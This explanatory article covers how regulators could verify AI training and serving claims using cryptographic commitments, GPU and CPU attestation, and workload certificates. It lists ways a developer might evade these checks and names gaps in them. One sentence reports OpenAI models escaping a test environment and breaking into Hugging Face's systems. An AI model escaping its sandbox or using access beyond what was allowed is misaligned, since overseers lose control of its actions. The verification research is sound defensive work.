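# Verifying AI computations with confidential computing and cryptographic commitments: cost, difficulty and scale

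## What does it mean to prove that an AI computation followed a rule?

Verifying AI computations means checking claims about how someone used AI chips, such as how much computation went into a model, what data it learned from, which tests it passed, or which model answers a customer's questions. The prover runs the computation and wants to show that it complied. The verifier checks the claim without relying on the prover's word. Both terms come from computer security, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies them to companies and governments. A verifier may be a regulator, a paying customer or a rival state. Under a treaty, a state may have to be prover and verifier at once, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out.

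The prover that matters for the design of such checks is one that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes this kind of prover and calls it a "covert adversary". Open refusal is easier to deal with, since a verifier can treat it as a sign of violation.

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it through an API, a service that takes in customers' text and returns the model's replies. The developer tells a regulator that it trained the model with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations, that the finished model passed a named test of its knowledge of biological weapons, and that customers are now using that same model. The product doesn't show whether any of these claims is true. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, don't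 include a record of how many operations were used. The developer could have made up the test report. And because customers see only text, the developer could save money by serving a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on model substitution, lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a version with its weights rounded to fewer bits, a fine-tuned variant, or a different model.

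Statistical tests on the answers can catch some of this. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect providers that send only a fraction of requests to a substitute model, which can't be detected from a single response. When a tenth of requests went to the substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of trials. That might be useful to a customer, but a treaty partner would want a much more reliable test, and neither could determine from any number of answers how much computation went into training.

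### Rules that a verifier could check

Shavit's list of checkable properties includes total training compute, the content of the training data (such as whether it includes code for cyber exploits), the settings of the run (such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning), and the finished model's scores on agreed benchmarks. A rule can combine these, for instance by capping a model's score on one benchmark if its training involved more than a given amount of reinforcement learning on code. Baker and colleagues add rules on deployment, such as a duty to filter certain requests or to give other countries access to a particular model. They argue that for nearly all these rules, the hard part is establishing which models, data and code the prover really used. After that, the verifier can run whatever test the rule calls for.

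Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. Under the EU's AI Act (current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run crosses the Californian threshold if later tuning adds 2 × 10^25, so the developer has to keep compute records throughout the model's life. A limit can also apply to processing speed, in operations per second, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers alongside total compute. Speed depends on the whole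 collection of chips, so checking it is more like taking an inventory of hardware than reading a log.

Legislators use 10^25 operations as a proxy for their concern about what large models can do. The European text reflects this by directing the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the technical rule from the policy aim. A verifier can confirm that a model stayed below X operations or scored below Y on a test, but someone else still has to work out whether those limits address the danger. Test scores are also imperfect proxies. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that passed a cryptographically sound audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

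### Why the developer cannot simply open its files

An inspector could settle the three claims by reading the training logs, copying the weights and repeating the test. Ordinary audits work roughly like that, and AI companies have begun to accept auditors in principle. The signatories of the Trump administration's AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The difficulty is deciding how much the auditor may see. Anyone who copies the weights has the product, and the code and data reveal the methods that competitors most want. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a further fear among states, that a rival who learns how their industrial or military systems work may find the weak points. Harack and colleagues call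 this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements.

Observing a building from outside is not enough to tell whether the AI computation inside followed a rule. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have had to distinguish between these uses for decades. Harmless and forbidden AI training runs are even more alike, because they may use identical hardware and differ only in their code and data, which the developer wants to keep secret.

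The verifier also has secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to pass, and a serious test of knowledge about biological weapons contains some of that knowledge. Harack proposes using software instead of a human inspector, who would remember what he saw. Both sides can read the program beforehand and confirm that it will release only a verdict.

### Fixing a record without showing it

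As a modest first step, a developer can use cryptography to fix the contents of its records now while keeping them private. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a file of several terabytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash. Some inputs must share a hash because there are more possible inputs than hashes, so the method's security depends on nobody being able to find two that do.

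A commitment is a short value that fixes a message without revealing it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the usual recipe, c = Hash(m ‖ r), where m is the message, r is a random value and ‖ means that the two stand end to end. The developer publishes c and keeps m and r. Later it can "open" the commitment by handing over both, and the verifier repeats the hash to see whether it gives c. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, name the two properties that a commitment needs:

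- Hiding: c reveals nothing about m.
- Binding: the developer cannot open c to a different message.

The random value r is needed for hiding. Suppose m were just the training compute, rounded to two digits. Without r, a regulator could hash every plausible figure and see which one matched.

Commitments let a verifier collect evidence now and decide later what to check. A developer that commits to its weights at the time of the biological-weapons test cannot later pass off other weights as the tested ones, but the verifier still needs evidence that each answer a customer receives came from the committed model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes applying this approach to a whole data centre, using devices that hash all data entering or leaving it so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash.

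Because a hash does not show who made it, the developer adds a digital signature, which it computes from the message with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. The usual standard, as Balan and colleagues state it, is that even someone who has collected many signed messages cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Signature schemes can become outdated, however. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, in December 2026 US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, schemes intended to withstand quantum computers. Reuters reported the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Software can switch to a new scheme fairly easily, but if a scheme built into a chip's circuitry falls out of use, the owner has to replace the hardware. *Hardware-Level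 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of hardware security.

A Merkle tree makes commitments practical for large collections by letting a verifier check a single document without the rest of the data. If the developer hashed its whole training set at once, the verifier would need all of it. For example, with training data in eight pieces, or shards, the developer hashes each shard to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four values. It repeats the step to get two values, and again to get one, called the root. The developer publishes only the root.

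To prove that shard 5 belongs to the set, the developer hands over the shard and three hashes: h6, h78 (which covers shards 7 and 8) and h1234 (which covers the first four). The verifier then computes:

```
h5    = H(shard 5)
h56   = H(h5 ‖ h6)
h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the last line matches the published root, shard 5 was in the set when the developer committed to it. The other seven shards stay private if the developer mixed a random value into each one before hashing. Doubling the number of shards adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for n shards needs log2(n) hashes. For 2^30 shards (about a billion), that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

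Proving that something is absent is harder. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, and the verifier can confirm the sorting, the developer can prove that a particular forbidden file is missing by showing two neighbouring entries that fall on either side of its hash. But this rules out only an exact copy, because moving one comma in the file gives it a different hash. Checking a rule that excludes a kind of data therefore requires searching the contents.

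### A fixed record can still be false

Suppose the developer used 3 × 10^25 operations but writes a log that shows 8 × 10^24. It commits to the log, then signs and publishes the commitment. The commitment is hiding and binding, and the signature and every Merkle proof are valid. The regulator has learned only that the developer has not changed the log since committing to it.

That is worth something. The developer had to compose the whole lie before it knew which part the regulator would ask about, and a false record of a long training run has a great many details to get right. Still, nothing so far connects the record to what the chips did. There are three known ways to make the connection:

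- Attested hardware: the chip signs a report on the software it is running, so that the evidence does not depend on the developer's word alone.
- Recomputation: the verifier picks parts of the record and has them re-run on machines that both sides trust, to see whether they give the recorded results.
- Mathematical proof: the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed inputs and code lead to the committed outputs, which reveals nothing else about them.

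They differ in cost and in whom the parties have to trust, and none has prevailed. All three were on the agenda when more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Declared and undeclared computation

Even a perfect link between record and chip covers only the work the developer chose to record. Baker and colleagues build their framework around this gap in a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review. They divide verification into checking the declared uses of compute and checking that there are no undeclared ones, then divide each part into subgoals. The right-hand column below applies these subgoals to the developer.

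| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How the developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work happened as declared | Log 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 3 × 10^25 |
| 1.B | Declared work meets the rule | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it fails the test |
| 2.A | Known chips did no other large-scale work | Train a second model in the same data centre and leave it out of the log |
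| 2.B | No large stock of unknown chips exists | Train the second model at a site the regulator has never heard of |

If all four hold, every large use of compute complied. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips over several months; the framework does not cover smaller jobs. A cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so strong checks do not make up for a weak one. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 20%, the regulator has about a 20% chance of catching the cheat. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat might also split a violation into parts each too small to count, so they suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall one, for instance at half.

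Lifland (2026) uses the same division in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a more recent proposal for AI companies to report what share of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers. Auditors would check both that the visible compute matches the report and that no hidden compute exists. Lifland argues that even rules about safeguards often need the second check, because a company could switch the safeguards off on unmonitored chips.

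Not every claim needs all four checks. A customer who wants to know which model produced an answer can ignore whatever else the developer's chips were doing. The claim about training compute is harder to verify than it looks, because the developer could do most of the training on undeclared chips, present the partly trained weights as a fresh start, and declare only the final stretch. Every operation in its log would be genuine, but the total would be too low. To rule that out, the regulator needs evidence of where the starting weights came from. Alternatively, it can use compute accounting, which checks that the declared jobs add up to all the work the known chips could have done, but then it also needs some assurance that there are no unknown chips.

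## How does a chip show what software it is running?

A developer can program its server to give a regulator any answer about which program is running. The developer controls the operating system and usually the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Both can normally read and change the memory of any program that runs on top of them. The answer counts as evidence only if it comes from a part of the processor that the developer cannot reprogram.

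A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. Running work there is called confidential computing. Its main buyers are cloud customers who want to rent computers without exposing their data to the owner. As Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, customers cannot be sure that their data stay private unless they know what code is handling them. The technology therefore has to show them which program is running, which is also what a regulator wants to know.

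### From a fused key to a released secret

In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party a signed report of what it is and what software it has loaded. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPUs do this. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the procedure on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, the software a computer uses to control the GPU.

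The procedure depends on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. The key is unique to the chip, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor inside the GPU can access it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. All the chip's later reports depend on the fused key and the circuitry around it, which are called the root of trust.

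When the GPU powers on, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and each piece then checks the next in the same way. This process, called secure boot, keeps modified firmware from starting because the firmware no longer matches its signature. According to NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.

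Secure boot limits what can run, but an outsider also needs a record of what did run. The chip therefore takes a measurement, a hash of each piece of software before it starts. On a CPU, the hashes typically go into a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

```
register = H(register ‖ H(firmware))
register = H(register ‖ H(kernel))
register = H(register ‖ H(application))
```

Each new value depends on the one before, so a malicious program that loads late cannot remove the trace of what loaded earlier. The verifier can repeat the calculation on the files it expects and compare the results.

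The verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the report. Without this number, the developer could save a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

The H100 signs the report with an attestation key rather than the fused key itself. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this attestation key from the fused secret and the firmware measurements, so changed firmware would produce a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

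To check the report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates between the attestation key and NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could otherwise supply a complete chain ending in an attacker's root certificate. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. If the chain and the signature are valid, it compares the measurements with the accepted values, which it downloads from another NVIDIA service. The result therefore depends on trusting NVIDIA for the chip's identity, its revocation status and the list of acceptable firmware.

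A passing report is most useful when the developer needs it to obtain something, such as a decryption key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the model's weights arrive encrypted and a separate service, the key broker, releases the key only after the machine has passed attestation. A regulator could protect its test questions on biological weapons in the same way, by encrypting them and releasing the key only to a machine that attests to the agreed testing program. If the developer swapped in a program that copies the questions, the measurement would differ and the broker would not release the key.

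The broker must also make sure that the key reaches the attested program and not someone who has passed along its report. The program can create a key pair inside the TEE and put the public key in the report. The broker then encrypts its answer with that public key, so only the program can read it. Gloria Z warns that if the weights or a customer's data enter the machine before the check is complete, they sit for a while in an environment that nobody has verified.

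### From small enclaves to virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE, protected a single application running on an untrusted operating system. Its protected areas, called enclaves, were unsuitable for most AI work because they had little memory and programmers had to write software specially for them.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The CPU creates a temporary key for each of these confidential virtual machines and encrypts their data before it reaches the memory chips. The hypervisor still manages memory and devices. It can read the machine's memory only in encrypted form, but it can observe which parts of memory the machine uses. Existing software runs with little or no change, and cloud companies including Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out these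 machines.

A virtual machine is more convenient but requires checking much more code. An SGX measurement has to cover one application, while a virtual machine's measurement also has to cover the operating system's kernel, the drivers and the startup scripts. A flaw in the kernel could let an attacker change everything else. Gloria Z recommends cutting the system down to a kernel, a startup program and the application, with no remote login and no tool for installing more software.

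None of this protects the GPU, where most of the AI computation happens. A GPU has its own processors and memory, which the CPU's encryption does not cover, and it needs readable data to compute. Encrypting the traffic to the GPU would achieve little if the GPU were running altered firmware, so it has to attest as well. The CPU's TEE is still necessary because the virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

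A verifier therefore needs two reports. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the usual pairing, a TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and assume the arrangement is secure. They write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues found a slightly different order on the H100. The driver and the GPU agree on keys during startup, and the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state once the checks have passed.

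If the H100 account is right, software in the virtual machine determines whether the GPU has passed. A remote regulator must then either receive the GPU's report directly or confirm that the measured software performs the check properly. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, takes the second approach. According to Gloria Z, the first program to run in Tinfoil's virtual machine requests reports from the attached GPUs and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs.

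### What happens to the data on the way

Suppose a customer sends a prompt to a model running on eight GPUs. The prompt travels over the internet under ordinary web encryption and enters the confidential virtual machine. The CPU keeps the prompt encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the prompt again and puts it in a staging area, called a bounce buffer, that both the GPU and the untrusted host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Answers return the same way, encrypted with a different key. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for different kinds of traffic on the H100, all derived from one secret that the driver and the GPU agree on at startup.

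The encryption method, AES-GCM, also adds a tag to each message so the receiver can detect any change. Each side keeps a count of messages and uses it in the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

Inside the GPU, the prompt sits in what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region, behind a firewall that keeps the host out. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues had a program on the host try to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main block of control registers, with confidential mode off and then on. About 8% of positions returned a nonzero value with the mode off, and only 1,042 (0.02%) did with it on. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining 1,042 are harmless.

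A firewall protects the H100's memory, but the memory is not encrypted. Sources disagree about the next generation, Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell adds memory encryption, but its evaluation did not include a Blackwell GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) describe the memory of the B300, a Blackwell GPU, as firewalled and unencrypted. They work for another vendor, Phala, and base this description on an architectural analysis by Gu and colleagues, who tested an H100. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode barely slowed calculations inside the B300, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but also with a very fast encryption circuit. Encryption matters mainly if someone might physically probe the memory, which is in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues think such an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

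When a model runs on eight GPUs, its intermediate results also travel between chips, over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and the switches that join them. The protection of this traffic differs between GPU generations. Hopper, the generation of the H100, has an eight-GPU mode that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA compensates by assigning all eight GPUs and their four switches to a single virtual machine, so no other customer shares the connections. The attestation also includes the switches' configuration. This may satisfy someone who rents the whole server and trusts the people in the building. But a regulator is checking those people, who could in principle tap the connections or alter what passes over them.

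Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newest generation, Vera Rubin, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single domain. NVIDIA calls it the first TEE to cover a whole rack. These are NVIDIA's own claims, without the kind of outside examination that Gu and colleagues gave the H100.

| Where the data are | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin rack (NVIDIA's claims) |
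|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD CPU | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD CPU | Inside the protected domain, with NVIDIA's own CPU |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer; direct encrypted access planned | Inside the protected domain |
| GPU memory | Firewalled, not encrypted | Firewalled; sources disagree about encryption | Protected, method not stated |
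| Between GPUs | Not encrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Inside the protected domain, up to 72 GPUs |

Direct encrypted access would let the GPU read a virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an alternative for Blackwell if the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them support it. But Gu and colleagues found from the release notes of a recent NVIDIA driver that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

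Encrypting the contents of messages does not hide everything about them. Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the CPU and the GPU. On the route that carries control commands, the H100 encrypted each command but left most of the information about the command queue readable. A hostile host could follow the progress of commands and change the queue's pointers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. On another route, a transfer's duration revealed something about its size. They could not assess the route that carries users' own programs and data, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant software closed. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

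A regulator with no interest in the customer's secrets still has reason to care about the queue, because the GPU could run a different sequence of commands from the one the program issued even though all the measurements were correct. Gu and colleagues regard this as a partial threat to execution integrity and recommend encrypting the queue information as well.

Blackwell also has a gap in the connections between GPUs. Several customers can share one eight-GPU server, each with a group of one, two or four GPUs. A program called Fabric Manager, which runs on the untrusted host, sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang tested this arrangement on a B300 server. A customer could verify the virtual machine, the GPUs' reports and confidential mode, and whether the connections appeared healthy. But the evidence did not identify the Fabric Manager program or the routes it had set.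 NVLink encryption should keep a misrouted message unreadable, though the customer still has to take the network's layout on trust. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own attested virtual machine and having it sign the routes.

### Reading an attestation report

The H100's report is short. It contains the verifier's challenge, 64 measurement records, a block of version information and a signature, and it comes with certificates. Each measurement record gives the type of measurement, its size and a hash.

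| Part | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The report comes from a key that NVIDIA certified for a genuine GPU and has not revoked | Where the GPU is, and whether someone has extracted its key |
| Challenge | The GPU signed the report after the verifier asked | What the GPU runs later |
| Version information | Which driver and firmware versions the verifier should look up | Whether those versions have flaws that nobody has found yet |
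| 64 measurement records | The firmware and configuration match NVIDIA's accepted values | Which AI program and model the GPU is working on |
| Signature | Nobody has altered the report since the GPU signed it | Whether the measurements covered everything that matters |

The GPU's report covers the chip's own firmware and settings and does not identify the model. Evidence about the AI program has to come from the CPU's report, which contains a measurement of the virtual machine as it started. If that measurement matches the regulator's hash of the approved virtual machine, the regulator knows that the approved software was loaded.

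Even then, the software may not behave as the regulator expects. Startup options, feature switches and environment settings can all change what a program does, and the measurement may not cover them. Suppose the approved program reads the model's location from an unmeasured setting that the developer supplies at startup. The developer can then point the program at a cheaper model without changing the report. Leaving a setting out of the measurement is a realistic mistake. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

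To fix this, the measured program can hash the model's weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. Even if the hash function works perfectly, the hash may not identify the model that is running. If the program hashes the weights and then rounds them to fewer bits, the hash describes a model slightly different from the one answering customers. If the hashing scheme leaves out the order of the numbers, perhaps to hide the model's design, two models that behave differently could have the same hash.

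A measurement also describes the software only as it was when loaded. If attackers later exploit a flaw in the kernel, they can replace program files or change settings without changing the recorded measurement. A new challenge may not reveal this, because the chip may sign the old measurement again with the new random number. A smaller system with fewer changeable parts makes such an attack harder, but the chip's report cannot rule it out.

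The regulator also cannot see flaws that were in the software from the start, because a hash of the finished program does not show whether the program is any good. Someone has to read the source code and then confirm that it produced the approved file. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many projects cannot yet do this and rely on a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, so the regulator has to trust another company as well. The list of accepted versions also needs upkeep. When researchers find a serious flaw in a version, it should be removed from the list, and machines running it should then fail the check even though nothing on them has changed.

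Finally, the chip cannot check whether the inputs are accurate. If the developer has falsified its compute log, an attested program could add up the entries correctly, and the chip would accurately report that the approved program had run, but the total would still be false. To avoid this, the attested program has to perform or monitor the training itself, which is the idea behind certificates for training and testing.

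The word "attestation" can be confusing because RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A chip's report contains no such assurances. It can support such a claim only by showing that a particular test program ran, and the claim then depends on how good the test is.

### Two proposals for a common format

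Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each have their own reports, certificates and lists of accepted values, so a verifier that deals with many data centres would need software for every combination. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, proposed two open formats in 2026 to reduce this work.

The Weight Custody Manifest is for AI developers that let customers run a model on their own machines. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine shows that it meets them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. It then produces a CPU report, and a GPU report if the conditions require one, tying together the challenge, the measurement of the program and a public key for the reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures,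 revocation status and freshness, and releases the decryption key only if everything matches. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

OPAQUE says that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. The example in the public version, however, runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic certificates, and none cryptographically verifies a GPU report, so a broker could pass them all and still accept a forged report. The tests can find mistakes in the logic of the exchange, but anyone who plans to rely on it has to test the real hardware separately. OPAQUE also acknowledges that a broker cannot distinguish a signature made by a genuine chip from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted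 from the chip.

The other format, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence), is a record of what happened while an AI system was running. In a press release, OPAQUE (2026) says the record shows which software ran, which policies applied, how sensitive the data were and which tools an AI agent used. TRACE combines existing standards and does not introduce a new kind of attestation. One is RATS, an internet standard for the roles and messages in remote attestation, which NVIDIA's key-release design also follows. Another is SLSA, a framework for showing how software was built.

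This comes closer to what a regulator wants because it covers what happens after the software loads. The chip can sign a measurement of the software that writes a TRACE record, but the record's accuracy also depends on that software to detect and correctly record each use of a tool, and on a person or another program to decide which data count as sensitive. OPAQUE's claim that TRACE can prove what an AI system "actually did" therefore holds only if the recording software is sound and nothing bypasses it. The press release cites the case in which OpenAI's models left a test environment by an unexpected path and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A signed log might have helped investigators afterwards, but only if the recording software had covered that path.

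AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among TRACE's founding collaborators, and the Linux Foundation will oversee it. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use it. NVIDIA is not among the founding collaborators named in the press release, although a record of AI work on its GPUs would need NVIDIA's certificates and accepted values.

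## How can certificates cover a model's training, testing and use?

An attested program can hash every file it reads or produces, not only a model's weights, and put the hashes in a part of the report that chip makers leave open for such data. The chip then signs the whole report, making it a workload certificate that links a computation's inputs and code to its outputs.

The developer in the running example could use one certificate for each of its three claims, about training compute, the biological-weapons test and the model that customers use:

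```
training:  H(data), H(code), H(settings)            →  H(weights)
test:      H(weights), H(test code), H(questions)   →  score
answer:    H(weights), H(prompt)                    →  H(answer)
```

The hash of the weights appears in all three. A regulator can compare the hashes without seeing the weights, the data or the questions.

| Certificate | What the developer might try | Why it fails |
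|---|---|---|
| Training | Present the record of a small run for a model that took a larger one | The larger run produced weights with a different hash |
| Test | Test a weaker model, or use easier questions | The hash of the weights or the questions does not match |
| Answer | Serve customers a cheaper or untested model | The answer carries a hash that no test certificate contains |

To support the claim about compute, the training certificate must also include a measure of the work done and the origin of the starting weights. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the GPU-hours behind each certificate, which a regulator could multiply by the chip's top speed to get an upper limit on the number of operations. The attested program must either generate the starting weights at random or take them from an earlier certified run, because earlier training on undeclared chips would otherwise go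 uncounted.

Most models also go through more than three steps. Fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights to fewer bits changes the weights and so produces a new hash. The developer needs a certificate for each such step, linking the old hash to the new one.

### Hashing the data as the program reads them

*Property attestation* is the use of signed measurements to prove something about a model or dataset. *Laminator* (2024) introduced a software framework for doing this with TEEs. Its prototype had to run the whole computation inside an Intel SGX enclave, which ruled out GPUs and large datasets. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100.

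The main difficulty was that training data often do not fit in protected memory. The data stay on a disk that the developer controls, and the training program fetches records in random order. If the program hashed the whole file at the start, the developer could change a record before the program read it. Hashing each record on arrival prevents this, but an ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, so the regulator could not compare the result with a known value for the dataset.

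Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. The program joins each record d to its position in the dataset, hashes the pair, and multiplies the results together in a finite field:

```
MSH = h(d1 ‖ 1) × h(d2 ‖ 2) × ... × h(dn ‖ n)
```

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so sampling the records randomly doesn't change the result. The position numbers prevent the developer from secretly substituting one record for another. If the program requests record 3 and the developer supplies record 7, the program hashes record 7 with the number 3, and the product changes. If the regulator has only an ordinary hash of the dataset, a separate certificate can show that that hash and the product came from the same data.

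Certification's share of the running time depends mostly on how much other work the program does. Hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task. Certification took 5.6% of the total time in training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. It took at most 2.3% in fine-tuning and 11.2% in a multiple-choice test. The figure was 38% for data preparation, which involves little computation per record.

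Certifying a single answer had a much higher overhead because the program first had to hash all the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Over a session of 50 prompts, it rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the program hashed the weights once. The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its detailed results slightly exceed that for both the test and the session. These results also exclude the slowdown from TDX itself, because the comparison runs used TDX too.

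A frontier training run is far larger than a run of GPT-2 on one GPU. If a run used many machines, each could certify its share of the data, and anyone could multiply the partial hashes to get the hash of the full set. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how to verify such a run if some machines are corrupted.

### Training code written to mislead

A certificate identifies the training code by its hash. That is enough if the regulator has read and approved the code, but developers change their code often and want to keep it secret. The regulator may then know only that some program turned the dataset into the weights.

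A developer could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips, encode its weights in a file that it calls training data, and submit a "training" program that copies the weights out of the file. The hashes would all be correct, the chip would sign a valid certificate, and the recorded compute would be tiny. Baker and colleagues describe this attack and a similar one on serving, in which the program passes safety-related questions to a safer model.

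The proposal for hardware-backed workload certificates adds a layer of system software to catch such tricks, and secure boot ensures that this software is present on the chips. A developer loading a job must declare whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights, training data and customers' data will be. The system software then checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the machine. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in that traffic. The system software can make the checks itself, or it can sign a log for the regulator to analyse later in a TEE or on a trusted cluster. The required safety tests can be run in the same ways.

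The proposal looks at activity within the cluster instead of simply treating the final output file as the trained model, because the developer could hide the real weights inside an output that looks harmless. The developer could also add chips that lack the system software and use them to pass unlogged data or instructions. To prevent this, each compliant chip could require proof that its neighbours are running the software too.

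Nobody yet knows how to make the central check reliable. Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems: given trustworthy system software, confirm what the workload code does and where the model and data are, even if the developer has tried to disguise them. One partial remedy is to require training code to have the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks:

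```
g_i     = gradient of L(f(W_i, X_i)) with respect to W_i
W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, ..., g_i)
```

Here W_i is the set of weights at step i, X_i is a batch of data, f is the model's calculation, and L measures its error. The gradient g_i measures how the error changes with each weight, and the update rule u turns the gradients into a change in the weights. The verifier supplies the code that connects these parts and keeps them isolated from each other. The verifier could also limit u to, say, 10,000 characters of code, and check the gradient with a different method.

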